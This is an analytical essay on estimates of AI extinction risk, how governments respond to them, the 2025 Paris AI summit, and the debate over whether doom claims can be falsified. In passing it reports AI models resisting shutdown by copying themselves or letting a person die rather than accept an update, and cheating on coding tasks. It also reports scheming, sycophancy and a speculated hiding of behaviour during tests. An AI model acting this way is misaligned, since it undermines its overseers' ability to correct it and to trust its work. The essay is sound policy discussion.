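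He concedes that AI is more uncertain than any of these. That weakens the comparison, because officials preparing for a pandemic can study earlier ones. His examples show that governments don't require precision before they act, but Narayanan and Kapoor are asking for some basis for the estimate, which is a lower standard.

For decisions under this kind of uncertainty, Tokson recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of leaving AI alone is extinction, while the worst outcome of regulating it unnecessarily seems to be some lost growth and delays to some useful inventions. Maximin therefore favours regulation without requiring anyone to estimate a probability. Tokson applied it in support of California's SB 1047, a bill to impose basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models.

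But maximin favours regulation only if regulation rules out the worst outcome. Basic safety requirements could at best make extinction less likely. Extinction would remain the worst outcome either way, so strict maximin ranks the two options equally. Breaking the tie by comparing the better outcomes would favour having no requirements, because a world that survives without them also avoids their cost. Tokson writes that regulation is justified if it "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk". That position is sensible, but it relies on comparing probabilities, which strict maximin ignores.

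Maximin gives even less guidance if regulation could itself do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the extinction risk. Strict rules in one country could drive the leading developers to a country with none, where one of them might lose control of its system and cause extinction. A halt to AI development might also prevent someone from inventing a treatment for a future pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. The pandemic scenario is far-fetched, but maximin disregards how likely each outcome is.

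Tokson could exclude the pandemic as too improbable to count, and he does restrict maximin to technologies that create a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. But sorting risks into trivial and nontrivial requires at least a rough estimate of their probability. A regulator who uses maximin still needs that estimate, though it can be less precise.

Tokson cites a recent survey to show that the risk is nontrivial. He says a majority of AI experts in it gave at least a 10% probability of human extinction or its functional equivalent. The AI Impacts survey then available, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, supports this for only one of its three extinction questions. On the question about humans failing to control advanced AI, 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%. On the other two, most respondents answered below 10%.

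The next AI Impacts survey, in which 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, came closer to Tokson's claim, but it appeared two years after he wrote. Even if everyone invited had been equally likely to reply, the margin of error for 1,489 respondents would be about 2.5 percentage points, so it is unclear whether the true share is above half.

Tokson's mistake barely weakens his argument, because a risk that 40% of respondents put at 10% or more is hardly trivial. A larger problem for him is that researchers who see a danger don't necessarily agree on what to do about it. Portfolio reports that when the December 2024 survey asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose slower, 34% chose faster and 29% chose the current pace. Respondents agreed much more on safety research, which 72% wanted to increase.

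### Pascal's wager and the break-even probability

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward and punishment are infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in some arguments about AI. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an official multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds the results, and chooses the policy with the highest total. If extinction counts as an infinite loss because it prevents every future human life, a one-in-a-trillion risk justifies the same sacrifices as a 10% risk.

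They accept that policymakers pay little attention to infinities, but think finite stakes lead to almost the same problem. With billions of lives at risk, even a 1% probability could seem to justify stopping AI development. They consider it extremely unwise to base such a decision on a number with no method behind it.

A break-even calculation shows how far a decision depends on the number. A measure is worth its cost if the extinction probability is higher than

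p = cost ÷ (relative risk reduction × loss)

The relative risk reduction is the share of the existing risk that the measure removes. A measure that cuts a 10% risk to 9.9%, for instance, achieves a relative reduction of 1%.

Suppose that each of the world's 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, so that extinction would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. A rule that costs $10 billion and reduces the risk of extinction by 1% breaks even if the risk without the rule is $10 billion ÷ (0.01 × $8 quadrillion), which is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. A halt to AI development that costs $10 trillion and reduces the risk by 10% breaks even if the risk without the halt is 1.25%, or one in 80. These inputs are all invented to illustrate the method.

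The table shows the expected benefit of both measures at several probabilities. The second probability is a thousandth of Khan's 15% and is roughly the level at which Narayanan and Kapoor would be comfortable calling someone a techno-optimist.

| Extinction probability | Expected benefit of the $10 billion rule | Expected benefit of the $10 trillion halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | $80 million: not worth it | $800 million: not worth it |
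| 0.015% (a thousandth of Khan's figure) | $12 billion: worth it | $120 billion: not worth it |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022 tournament) | $304 billion: worth it | $3 trillion: not worth it |
| 3% (AI experts, 2022 tournament) | $2.4 trillion: worth it | $24 trillion: worth it |
| 10% (AI Impacts median, 2024) | $8 trillion: worth it | $80 trillion: worth it |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed by a factor of eight, but the less burdensome rule is justified on either group's figure. Whether the halt is justified depends on which figure is used. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against the most burdensome proposals, as their example of stopping AI development suggests. It is much weaker against a rule that would be justified even at a probability they consider optimistic.

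These sums also show where ordinary caution turns into Pascal's wager. With the finite loss assumed here, neither measure is worth its cost at a probability of one in a million. If counting future generations made the loss a thousand times larger, the rule would be worth its cost at one in 8 million and the halt at one in 80,000. As the loss grows, the break-even probability shrinks towards zero and the estimate matters less. People who cite 10% don't need to assume such a large loss, because they aren't asking anyone to act on a tiny probability.

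The costs are disputed too. A long halt might delay growth and medical progress worth far more than $10 trillion. If it cost $100 trillion and still reduced the risk by 10%, it would break even at an extinction probability of 12.5%, so a probability of 10% would no longer justify it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a probability of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for the faster growth that AI might bring.

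The risk reduction is at least as uncertain as the probability, though people seldom quote figures for it. If the $10 billion rule reduced the risk by 0.01% instead of 1%, its break-even probability would rise from 0.0125% to 1.25%, the same as for the halt. If it had no effect, it would waste $10 billion at any probability. Whether a cheap rule would work may therefore be a more useful question than whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

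A halt could also raise the risk. Suppose it has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 10% and a 40% chance of raising it by 10%, perhaps because development continues in secret. On average it then cuts the risk by only 2%, and the break-even probability rises to 6.25%. At even odds the average effect is zero, and no extinction probability could justify the cost. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions usually make things worse, a higher p(doom) strengthens the case against restrictions. But they would need evidence about the effects of restrictions, and showing that extinction estimates are unreliable doesn't provide it.

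The recent study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did ask experts about the effects of policy. They gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but only five when they assumed that people had put "pragmatic mitigations" in place. The remaining five included weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The experts evidently thought that policy could help a lot, but a policymaker who uses these results is still depending on expert judgement.

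Some rules may not need an extinction figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%, although superforecasters are usually the less worried group.

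If every such event did $100 billion of damage, the expected loss by the experts' figure would be $62 billion. A $10 billion rule would have to prevent about 16% of that loss to be worth its cost, and a $500 million rule less than 1%. Assuming $100 billion per event favors the rules, because an accident that killed 50 people would meet the definition with far less financial damage. But Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a rule that passed this test, since it would be worth having even if AI never threatened human extinction.

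### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

In late 2024 the argument over extinction probabilities became part of a wider dispute over how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collected examples from people who wanted a high standard. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told California's governor, in a letter about SB 1047, that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risks, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and 15 co-authors took the milder position that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted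 "highly committal" policies.

The same standard can also block rules on the present harms that critics of extinction talk wanted governments to address. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre, who called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because he saw no massive evidence of such discrimination.

Casper and colleagues object to waiting for evidence, though not to using it. They argue that the people who could supply it often have reasons not to. For example, Bing Chat threatened some users after Microsoft launched it in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, though one would have helped other researchers.

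They also warn that a technology can look safe until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth, in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle with a 28% chance of disaster on every flight would have about a 5% chance of completing nine in a row. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is similarly weak evidence that systems nobody has built yet will be safe, though it isn't evidence that they will be dangerous either.

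Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they say it is a reason to introduce a reporting requirement sooner, because the requirement produces the missing information.

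They list 15 goals for governments, such as protecting whistleblowers and having developers register their most advanced systems, commission outside risk assessments and report serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of the goals. The United States had fully met one, by setting up a national AI institute.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence to the tactics of the tobacco industry. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that companies can use demands for evidence to delay regulation, but not that people who demand evidence about AI are wrong. Tobacco researchers could compare lung cancer rates in smokers and non-smokers, but nobody can make a similar comparison for AI extinction. Casper and colleagues also point out that five members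 of the Bommasani group had company affiliations that their article didn't disclose. Readers deserved to know about the affiliations, but the affiliations don't show whether the article's argument is sound.

Bommasani, Narayanan and 18 others continued to argue for evidence-based policy in *Science* later in 2025. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites both their article and the paper by Casper and colleagues. Casper and colleagues themselves raise the two objections most relevant to the 15 goals. One is that the requirements would be too burdensome. They reply that process rules usually cost much less than bans and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to meet some of the most demanding requirements. That is reassuring about the largest companies, but a smaller developer might not have staff to write the reports, and the paper gives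 no estimate of the costs.

The other objection is that reporting requirements could lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers that it was necessary, which is how evidence-based policy should work. The reply is good as long as officials read the reports carefully. But they could also treat every reported fault as a sign of approaching catastrophe, or not read the reports at all, which would waste the developers' work.

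The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but didn't specify what regulators should do about them. Casper and colleagues want the law to compel developers to provide the information. Their best reason is that lawyers routinely warn engineers not to describe a product's dangers in emails, which an opposing lawyer could later show to a jury. A company that follows this advice will have little to disclose voluntarily, even if it sincerely supports evidence-based policy.

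## February 2025: the Paris summit turns away from safety

The French government hosted an AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the third in the series that Britain had begun at Bletchley Park. Extinction hardly came up. Fifty-eight countries signed a statement that did not mention catastrophic risk, and JD Vance, the new American vice-president, told the audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety. People who cited extinction probabilities lost influence in Paris, although neither Vance nor the French hosts showed that the figures were wrong.

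### How a safety summit became an "action" summit

At Bletchley in 2023, France and the other participating countries declared that "substantial risks" could come from people misusing AI or losing control of it. Transformer's *Leaked*, which revealed the Paris statement before the summit, recalls that governments also agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to work out at what point the risk from an advanced AI model would become severe. They wanted proposals ready before the next meeting, which they were already calling the AI Action Summit.

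France had chosen the new name well before Donald Trump won the American election in November 2024. In July the host of a Washington AI Network podcast (2024) introduced Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, as the leader of "what they're calling an AI Action Summit". Five days later Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, argued that France could change the tone that Britain had set at Bletchley with strong American support, once it had worked out an alternative.

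Bouverot proposed a broader agenda instead. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," she told AFP, in a report carried by The News International. Safety became one of five themes, alongside work, AI for the public good, global governance, and culture and innovation. This met some of the complaints in the civil-society letter against Bletchley. Kamala Harris, Vance's predecessor, had made a similar complaint in London on Bletchley's opening day, when she asked whether it was not existential for an old man if he lost his health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

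The French organisers also repeated the science-fiction objection. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that Bouverot dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

In an interview before the summit, Bouverot justified leaving loss of control off the agenda by saying that there was no evidence of that risk today. This was too strong. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research had reported that several leading models tried to copy themselves to another server when faced with a threat of shutdown. The researchers had invented the threat, so the result, like that of the Claude 4 test Hinton cited later, is weak evidence about how AI behaves outside a test. But weak evidence was a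 reason to put the subject on the agenda and let scientists argue about it.

Bouverot wanted the summit to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. Yoshua Bengio thought that governments should take precautions against a loss of control even without a consensus, because the consequences could be severe. Tokson's earlier disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor was similar, but it was about laws that restrict people's freedom, which discussing a risk at a summit does not do.

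The hosts also had a document that met Bouverot's own standard, the International AI Safety Report. Governments had commissioned it to summarise what researchers knew about the risks, and Bengio had led about 100 scientists in writing it. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, discussion of the report took place in a back room, and other organisations hastily arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris. Discussion of current harms was also "notably muted". So there was less talk of extinction, as some critics had wanted, but little of the discussion of bias and surveillance that they had also wanted.

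Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that when he described Europe's approach to AI, he left out safety and fundamental rights, which the European Commission had treated as central since 2020.

### Vance's speech

Vance spoke on the second day for about 15 minutes. Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) has the transcript. He said near the beginning that he was not there "to talk about AI safety, which was the title of the conference" in 2023, but to talk about AI opportunity. He then argued that American AI would remain the world's best, that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that it would create jobs for American workers.

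His best-known line was "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said people would win it by building power plants and chip factories.

JD Vance did not dispute any extinction probability or give his own estimate of how likely AI was to cause serious harm. He never mentioned extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. He used "risk" or a form of it three times, never for a danger from AI. He said that conferences like this one were often too risk-averse, that small firms risked huge fines under European privacy law, and that overregulation could deter innovators from taking necessary risks.

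Vance therefore set the subject of extinction aside without refuting anything. A listener could agree with him that AI might start a new industrial revolution and still believe that it had a 10% chance of killing everyone. Larger benefits from AI raise the probability of extinction needed to justify a restriction, but that threshold still has to be compared with the actual probability, which Vance did not address.

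Vance's one relevant forecast, made in a passage about jobs, was that AI "will never replace human beings". Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey thought that machines might be able to do every occupation before the end of the century. Vance's forecast could still hold then, because machines might not take every job they could do, but he gave no reason for saying "never". Hickman's complaint about people who hide their forecasts in words also applies to Vance.

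Near the end of his speech, Vance told a story about holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He had taken the danger of misuse seriously earlier in the speech, when he accused authoritarian governments of using stolen AI for surveillance and propaganda and promised to stop hostile countries from getting AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people".

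Vance's comparison of AI to a sabre works for misuse, but it leaves out the danger that most worries Hinton and Bengio, which is that a very capable AI system might act against the wishes of the people using it. A sabre never does this. People who put the probability of extinction at 10% disagree with those who put it near zero about whether AI might, and anyone who accepts the comparison has already sided with Vance on that question.

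Vance then warned that if governments held AI back, they would alter "the very future of the project" that Lafayette and the American founders had started. This is also a claim about an enormous loss, made without a probability or a method. A politician who applied Narayanan and Kapoor's standard evenly would have to question it too.

Vance's argument about incumbents had more substance. He said that those demanding regulation most aggressively were very often companies that already had a market advantage, and that governments should ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the incumbent, which is a sensible question about any rule. The blogger thezvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, replied that the largest technology companies had in fact opposed the relevant regulations. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all resisted California's SB 1047, which supports thezvi's point, though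 Sam Altman had also asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023. Ignacio Cofone, in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, doubted that the argument was sincere, because the administration was retreating from strict antitrust enforcement. Even if Vance was right about the companies' motives, that would not show how dangerous AI is.

In the last minute of his speech, Vance added that this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". His argument closely resembles the 2023 objection that extinction warnings distract from present harms, but Vance wanted attention on economic opportunity instead, and he spoke for a government that planned to regulate less. He did not make clear which safety concerns he would keep. They evidently included those about hostile governments, but he named no others from the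 debate about advanced AI.

### The statement and the two refusals

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the full statement with its 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China, India, Japan and France signed. DW (2025) remarked on China's support because the United States and Britain had not signed.

The signatories set six priorities, including widening access to AI, avoiding market concentration, encouraging good effects on jobs, and making AI sustainable "for people and the planet". They discussed AI's energy use for the first time at one of these summits and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety. But the only risks they specifically promised to keep addressing were those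 to "information integrity", meaning roughly the spread of false or manipulated information. They did not report on the thresholds for severe risk that governments had agreed at Seoul to identify.

The United States and Britain did not immediately explain why they refused to sign the statement, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Vance did not mention the statement in his speech. *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reports that the Trump administration had opposed the language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. If so, the Americans rejected the statement because of its social and environmental commitments, not because it omitted catastrophic risk. thezvi claims that the American delegation had demanded that the statement omit existential risk, then refused to sign anyway.

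Downing Street gave different reasons. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on how countries would govern AI together and failed to address "harder questions" about national security. It denied any link with the American refusal. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the government said it agreed with much of the text. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with.

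His puzzlement is understandable, and Britain may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington. *UK and US snub France* says that Downing Street "appears to have sided" with the Americans. But the BBC also reports that Britain signed other agreements at the summit, including one on sustainability, so it is unlikely to have objected to sustainable AI. Taken at face value, Britain's complaint about security was that the statement did too little about a serious danger, so it would be a mistake to treat the refusal as opposition to safety.

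Some people who worried about catastrophic risk were pleased that both countries had refused to sign. thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who argued before the signing that the United States should not endorse a statement that did not address the danger of losing control of AI. The refusals could therefore please people who thought the statement not nearly cautious enough as well as people who thought it too cautious.

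### Praise and criticism

Vance's supporters mostly praised him for moving the discussion away from safety. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, called the speech a "full-throated rejection" of European regulation based on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against possible harm before anyone has proved it. Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" and agreed that governments should stop treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Neither gave a reason to think that the probability of extinction was low.

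Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University also welcomed the turn away from AI safety, but he wanted governments to keep institutions that test AI models, "under whatever name", so that companies would continue assessing "real, foreseeable risks". For a critic of extinction figures, this position is more useful than simply approving of Vance, because governments can test whether a model helps someone build a weapon without first agreeing on a p(doom).

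On the other side, Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, who called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted more urgency because AI was improving fast. He expected human-level AI by 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the leaked statement's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Stephen Casper, who had criticised calls to wait for more evidence, asked people to imagine a climate summit renamed the "Energy Action Summit", where governments raised money for fossil fuels and agreed on a text that didn't mention the climate.

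Russell's charge is harsh for a non-binding document. A sentence about catastrophe, like the several in the Bletchley declaration, would not have made any AI system safer. The missing follow-up to Seoul was a greater loss. If governments had agreed at what point a model's abilities became too dangerous, they could have checked companies against that threshold, whatever they thought of the 10% figure.

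The companies themselves did more of what they had promised. thezvi reviewed new safety frameworks that Amazon, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had published around the time of the summit, after others from Google and Meta. He thought their quality varied a lot, and all of them were voluntary. The French hosts had left the danger of losing control of AI off the summit's agenda, but xAI addressed it in its draft, admitting that its plans for dealing with it were "not fully developed".

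In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Peter Wildeford thought Vance was "right about a lot" but warned against treating concern about safety as obsolete. He wrote that the consensus on AI had changed every year since 2022, and he expected it to change again in 2026. By the autumn of that year, newspapers around the world had reported Hinton's 10% estimate.

### After Paris

Because Vance's speech and the institutes' new names came so close together, it is tempting to see one cause behind all of them. The dates suggest at least two:

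| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governments in Seoul refer to the next meeting as the AI Action Summit |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes President Biden's executive order on AI and signs his own |
| 7 February 2025 | EU delegations receive the text of the Paris statement |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks, and the United States and Britain decline to sign |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute |
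| June 2025 | The United States renames its AI Safety Institute |
| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit |

Vance's speech cannot have changed the Paris statement. The cover note to the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that delegations had the text four days earlier, and Transformer found the final version identical to the leaked draft. American diplomats could still have influenced an earlier draft, since Trump had taken office on 20 January. But France had been planning a broader summit since the previous spring, so it probably needed little persuading.

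The Paris summit had little influence on American policy, which the administration had already decided. Vance told his audience that, following the president's January order, the administration was already writing an AI action plan to avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime".

Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had grown out of Sunak's taskforce, became the AI Security Institute three days after the summit. Richards cited the change as evidence that other countries were moving beyond safety, but the institute's new instructions only partly support him. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. They kept the most extreme dangers and dropped bias, one of the present harms that critics of extinction talk had accused governments of neglecting. Three days was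 also little time to rename a government body in response to a speech, and the emphasis on security matches what Downing Street had just said about the statement.

When MacCarthy wrote about Paris, he expected the American institute's future to depend on the new administration's review of Biden's policies. In June 2025, four months after the summit, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Researchers can't demonstrate a 10% chance of extinction the way they can demonstrate that a model gives useful advice on making a toxin. Of all these changes, this instruction comes closest to the objection that the extinction figures have no evidence behind them.

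The influence of Paris is easier to see in the next summit, in New Delhi. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, had co-hosted the French summit, and his government named its own the AI Impact Summit. It organised the programme around "people, planet and progress", which is close to the title of the Paris statement, and assigned safe and trusted AI to one of seven working groups. India would probably have put economic development first regardless of who hosted before it, but if France had kept the Bletchley format, Modi's government would itself have had to remove "safety" from the summit's title.

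## 2025 to summer 2026: the charge that the claim cannot be proved wrong

After Paris, critics developed an older complaint that the extinction warnings are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could show them to be false. Some say the theory behind the risk makes no predictions that anyone can check before the disaster. Others object to the number itself, because no outcome could refute a figure like 10%.

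One of these charges can apply to a forecast when the other does not. Geologists who give a city a 30% chance of a large earthquake within 30 years rely on a theory of faults that they can test in many ways. But neither a large earthquake nor 30 years without one would refute the 30% estimate.

### Andreessen asks for a hypothesis

Marc Andreessen made this charge in June 2023, in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, as Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. He called the position of people who fear extinction "non-scientific" on the website of his investment firm, a16z, and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He also asked what would falsify it and how anyone would know they were approaching a danger zone. He wrote that the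 usual answer was "You can't prove it won't happen!"

His question about the danger zone is the most useful of these, because a government could act on a good answer without settling on a p(doom). Governments promised at Seoul in 2024 to answer a similar question, but they left it out of the Paris statement.

Andreessen did not hold his own claims to the same standard. He wrote that AI has no goals and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will", but he did not say what behaviour would change his mind. He then compared his opponents to an apocalypse cult and suggested that some were paid to be doomers. Even if he were right about them, that would not affect whether their hypothesis can be tested.

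### The case against Yudkowsky and Soares

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the charge much more carefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay published on 25 November 2025 on the website of Mechanize, the AI company they founded. The essay criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The three founders begin by acknowledging that their critics say Mechanize's work will destroy the world, so they were also defending their business.

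Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if developers keep using anything like today's training methods, they will build AI whose preferences are very different from human ones, and that once this AI is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They compare training to evolution. Someone who knew only that natural selection favours survival and reproduction would have struggled to predict that humans would enjoy ice cream, and in their view it is just as hard to predict what preferences a trained AI will have once it has more power.

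Barnett and colleagues ask for a prediction about models that already exist, and say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory of how training works "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has consequences only for future superintelligence.

Barnett and colleagues also think the theory has had chances to fail. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that training never covered, and they rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence because developers trained the models to produce it. Barnett and colleagues reply that someone could dismiss any good behaviour that way. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

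The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks. People know from long experience that coworkers almost never poison anyone, and nobody trained the coworker to bring cookies. If the office had rejected thousands of candidates until it found one who brought cookies, the cookies would be less evidence of that person's generosity.

The absence of murder plots by AI models doesn't help either side much. In a point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work’s essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. notes that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, both theories predict the peaceful behaviour people see. But then Barnett and colleagues are right to ask what else the pessimists' theory predicts.

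Their objection to the evolution analogy is better. Evolution can change an animal's behaviour only through its genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train a model, directly adjusts all the numbers in the model's network. Barnett and colleagues therefore compare training to upbringing. A child raised where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

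S.K. replies that upbringing is less reliable than this, since people have kept having extramarital sex in societies that condemn it. Barnett and colleagues could answer that most of those people still believed it was wrong. Together, the two examples suggest that training may be better at teaching a model what people approve of than at making the model act on it.

### Alien drives or human ones

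Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing models, listing six kinds of misbehaviour in the book's online supplement, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and tried to write self-spreading malware, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update. Chatbots fed some users' delusions, and in a scenario invented by Anthropic, several models chose to let a person die rather than accept an update. Yudkowsky and Soares say the list looks just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts.

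Barnett and colleagues attribute the behaviors on the same list to human drives, since people also cheat, flatter and blackmail, and Hitler was human. S.K. answers with odder examples, such as a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also points out that Grok's outburst apparently followed an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that few people would respond to such an instruction by playing Hitler.

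The same six incidents fit both theories because neither was specific enough beforehand. For the incidents to test the theories, Yudkowsky and Soares, who attribute alien drives to models, and Barnett and colleagues, who attribute human drives, would each have had to name some misbehaviour that the other side's theory ruled out.

The label may not matter much for safety. One reader of Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that a superintelligent human would also be very dangerous, because they would have preferences other people don't share. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motivations might still be reliable enough for real use, although he thinks it would be "extremely dangerous" to rely on such an AI to turn down opportunities for power. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares but shares their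 alarm at the idea of having to try this.

### The comparison with theology

Barnett and colleagues conclude that the book's method is closer to theology than to science. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about ideal, immensely powerful beings that don't exist, explain their concepts through parables, and arrive at a choice between salvation and the end of the world. They would not call every false belief theological. Belief in a flat Earth, for instance, came from misreading things people had observed.

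The description fits much of the book's style. But people sometimes have to reason about a disaster before anything like it has happened. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They could trust the answer because they had tested much of the underlying physics in laboratories. This example supports Barnett and colleagues' call for a theory with tested parts, and it also shows that an unprecedented catastrophe is a legitimate subject for science.

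### Whether early systems reveal later ones

The pessimists offer so few tests mainly because they expect the important change to come late. Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a time before AI can overpower people and a time after. In their view, engineers can correct mistakes only in the earlier period, but their solutions have to work on the first try in the later one.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line will be so sharp. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. They expect AI to spend time at a similar level of power, when people can notice problems and fix them. OpenAI's models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

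A gradual change would help only if the problems appeared along the way. S.K. thinks that leading models can probably detect tests, and that a model might not attempt anything until it knew it could succeed. Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable, and that a logical argument can still be a good reason to worry about it. That is true, but such an argument is only as reliable as its premises, which here concern machines that nobody has observed.

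The lack of tests should therefore reduce confidence in high estimates more than it reduces concern about the risk. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 95% is claiming to know how training will turn out and needs a well-tested theory, while someone who says 5% because nobody knows how it will turn out is claiming much less. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* takes a similar position and agrees that a credible theory should make testable predictions about earlier systems. It treats the pessimists' disagreements with one another as a reason to be wary of high probabilities, but not as a reason to be much less concerned about the risk.

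Defenders of the pessimists also reply that the charge applies equally to rival forecasts. Suppose a pessimist and a sceptic both expect AI to become steadily more capable until 2035 and disagree only about what happens next. No observation before 2035 can count against the pessimist without counting equally against the sceptic, so the sceptic's forecast that people will stay in control is just as untestable for now. The pessimists can add that they did make a risky prediction compared with people who thought powerful AI was impossible or a century away.

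The reply works only if both forecasts have dates. Without them, no number of safe years could refute the claim that AI will destroy humanity one day, though an extinction caused by AI would refute the claim that it never will. With dates, evidence can slowly accumulate for either forecast. Suppose the pessimist expects a 50% chance of extinction in the ten years after superintelligence arrives, the sceptic expects 1%, and an observer trusts them equally. If the ten years pass safely, the observer should raise the probability that the sceptic is right from 50% to about 66%. An extinction would favour the pessimist by 50 to 1, but the observer would not survive to use that evidence.

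### A number that no outcome can refute

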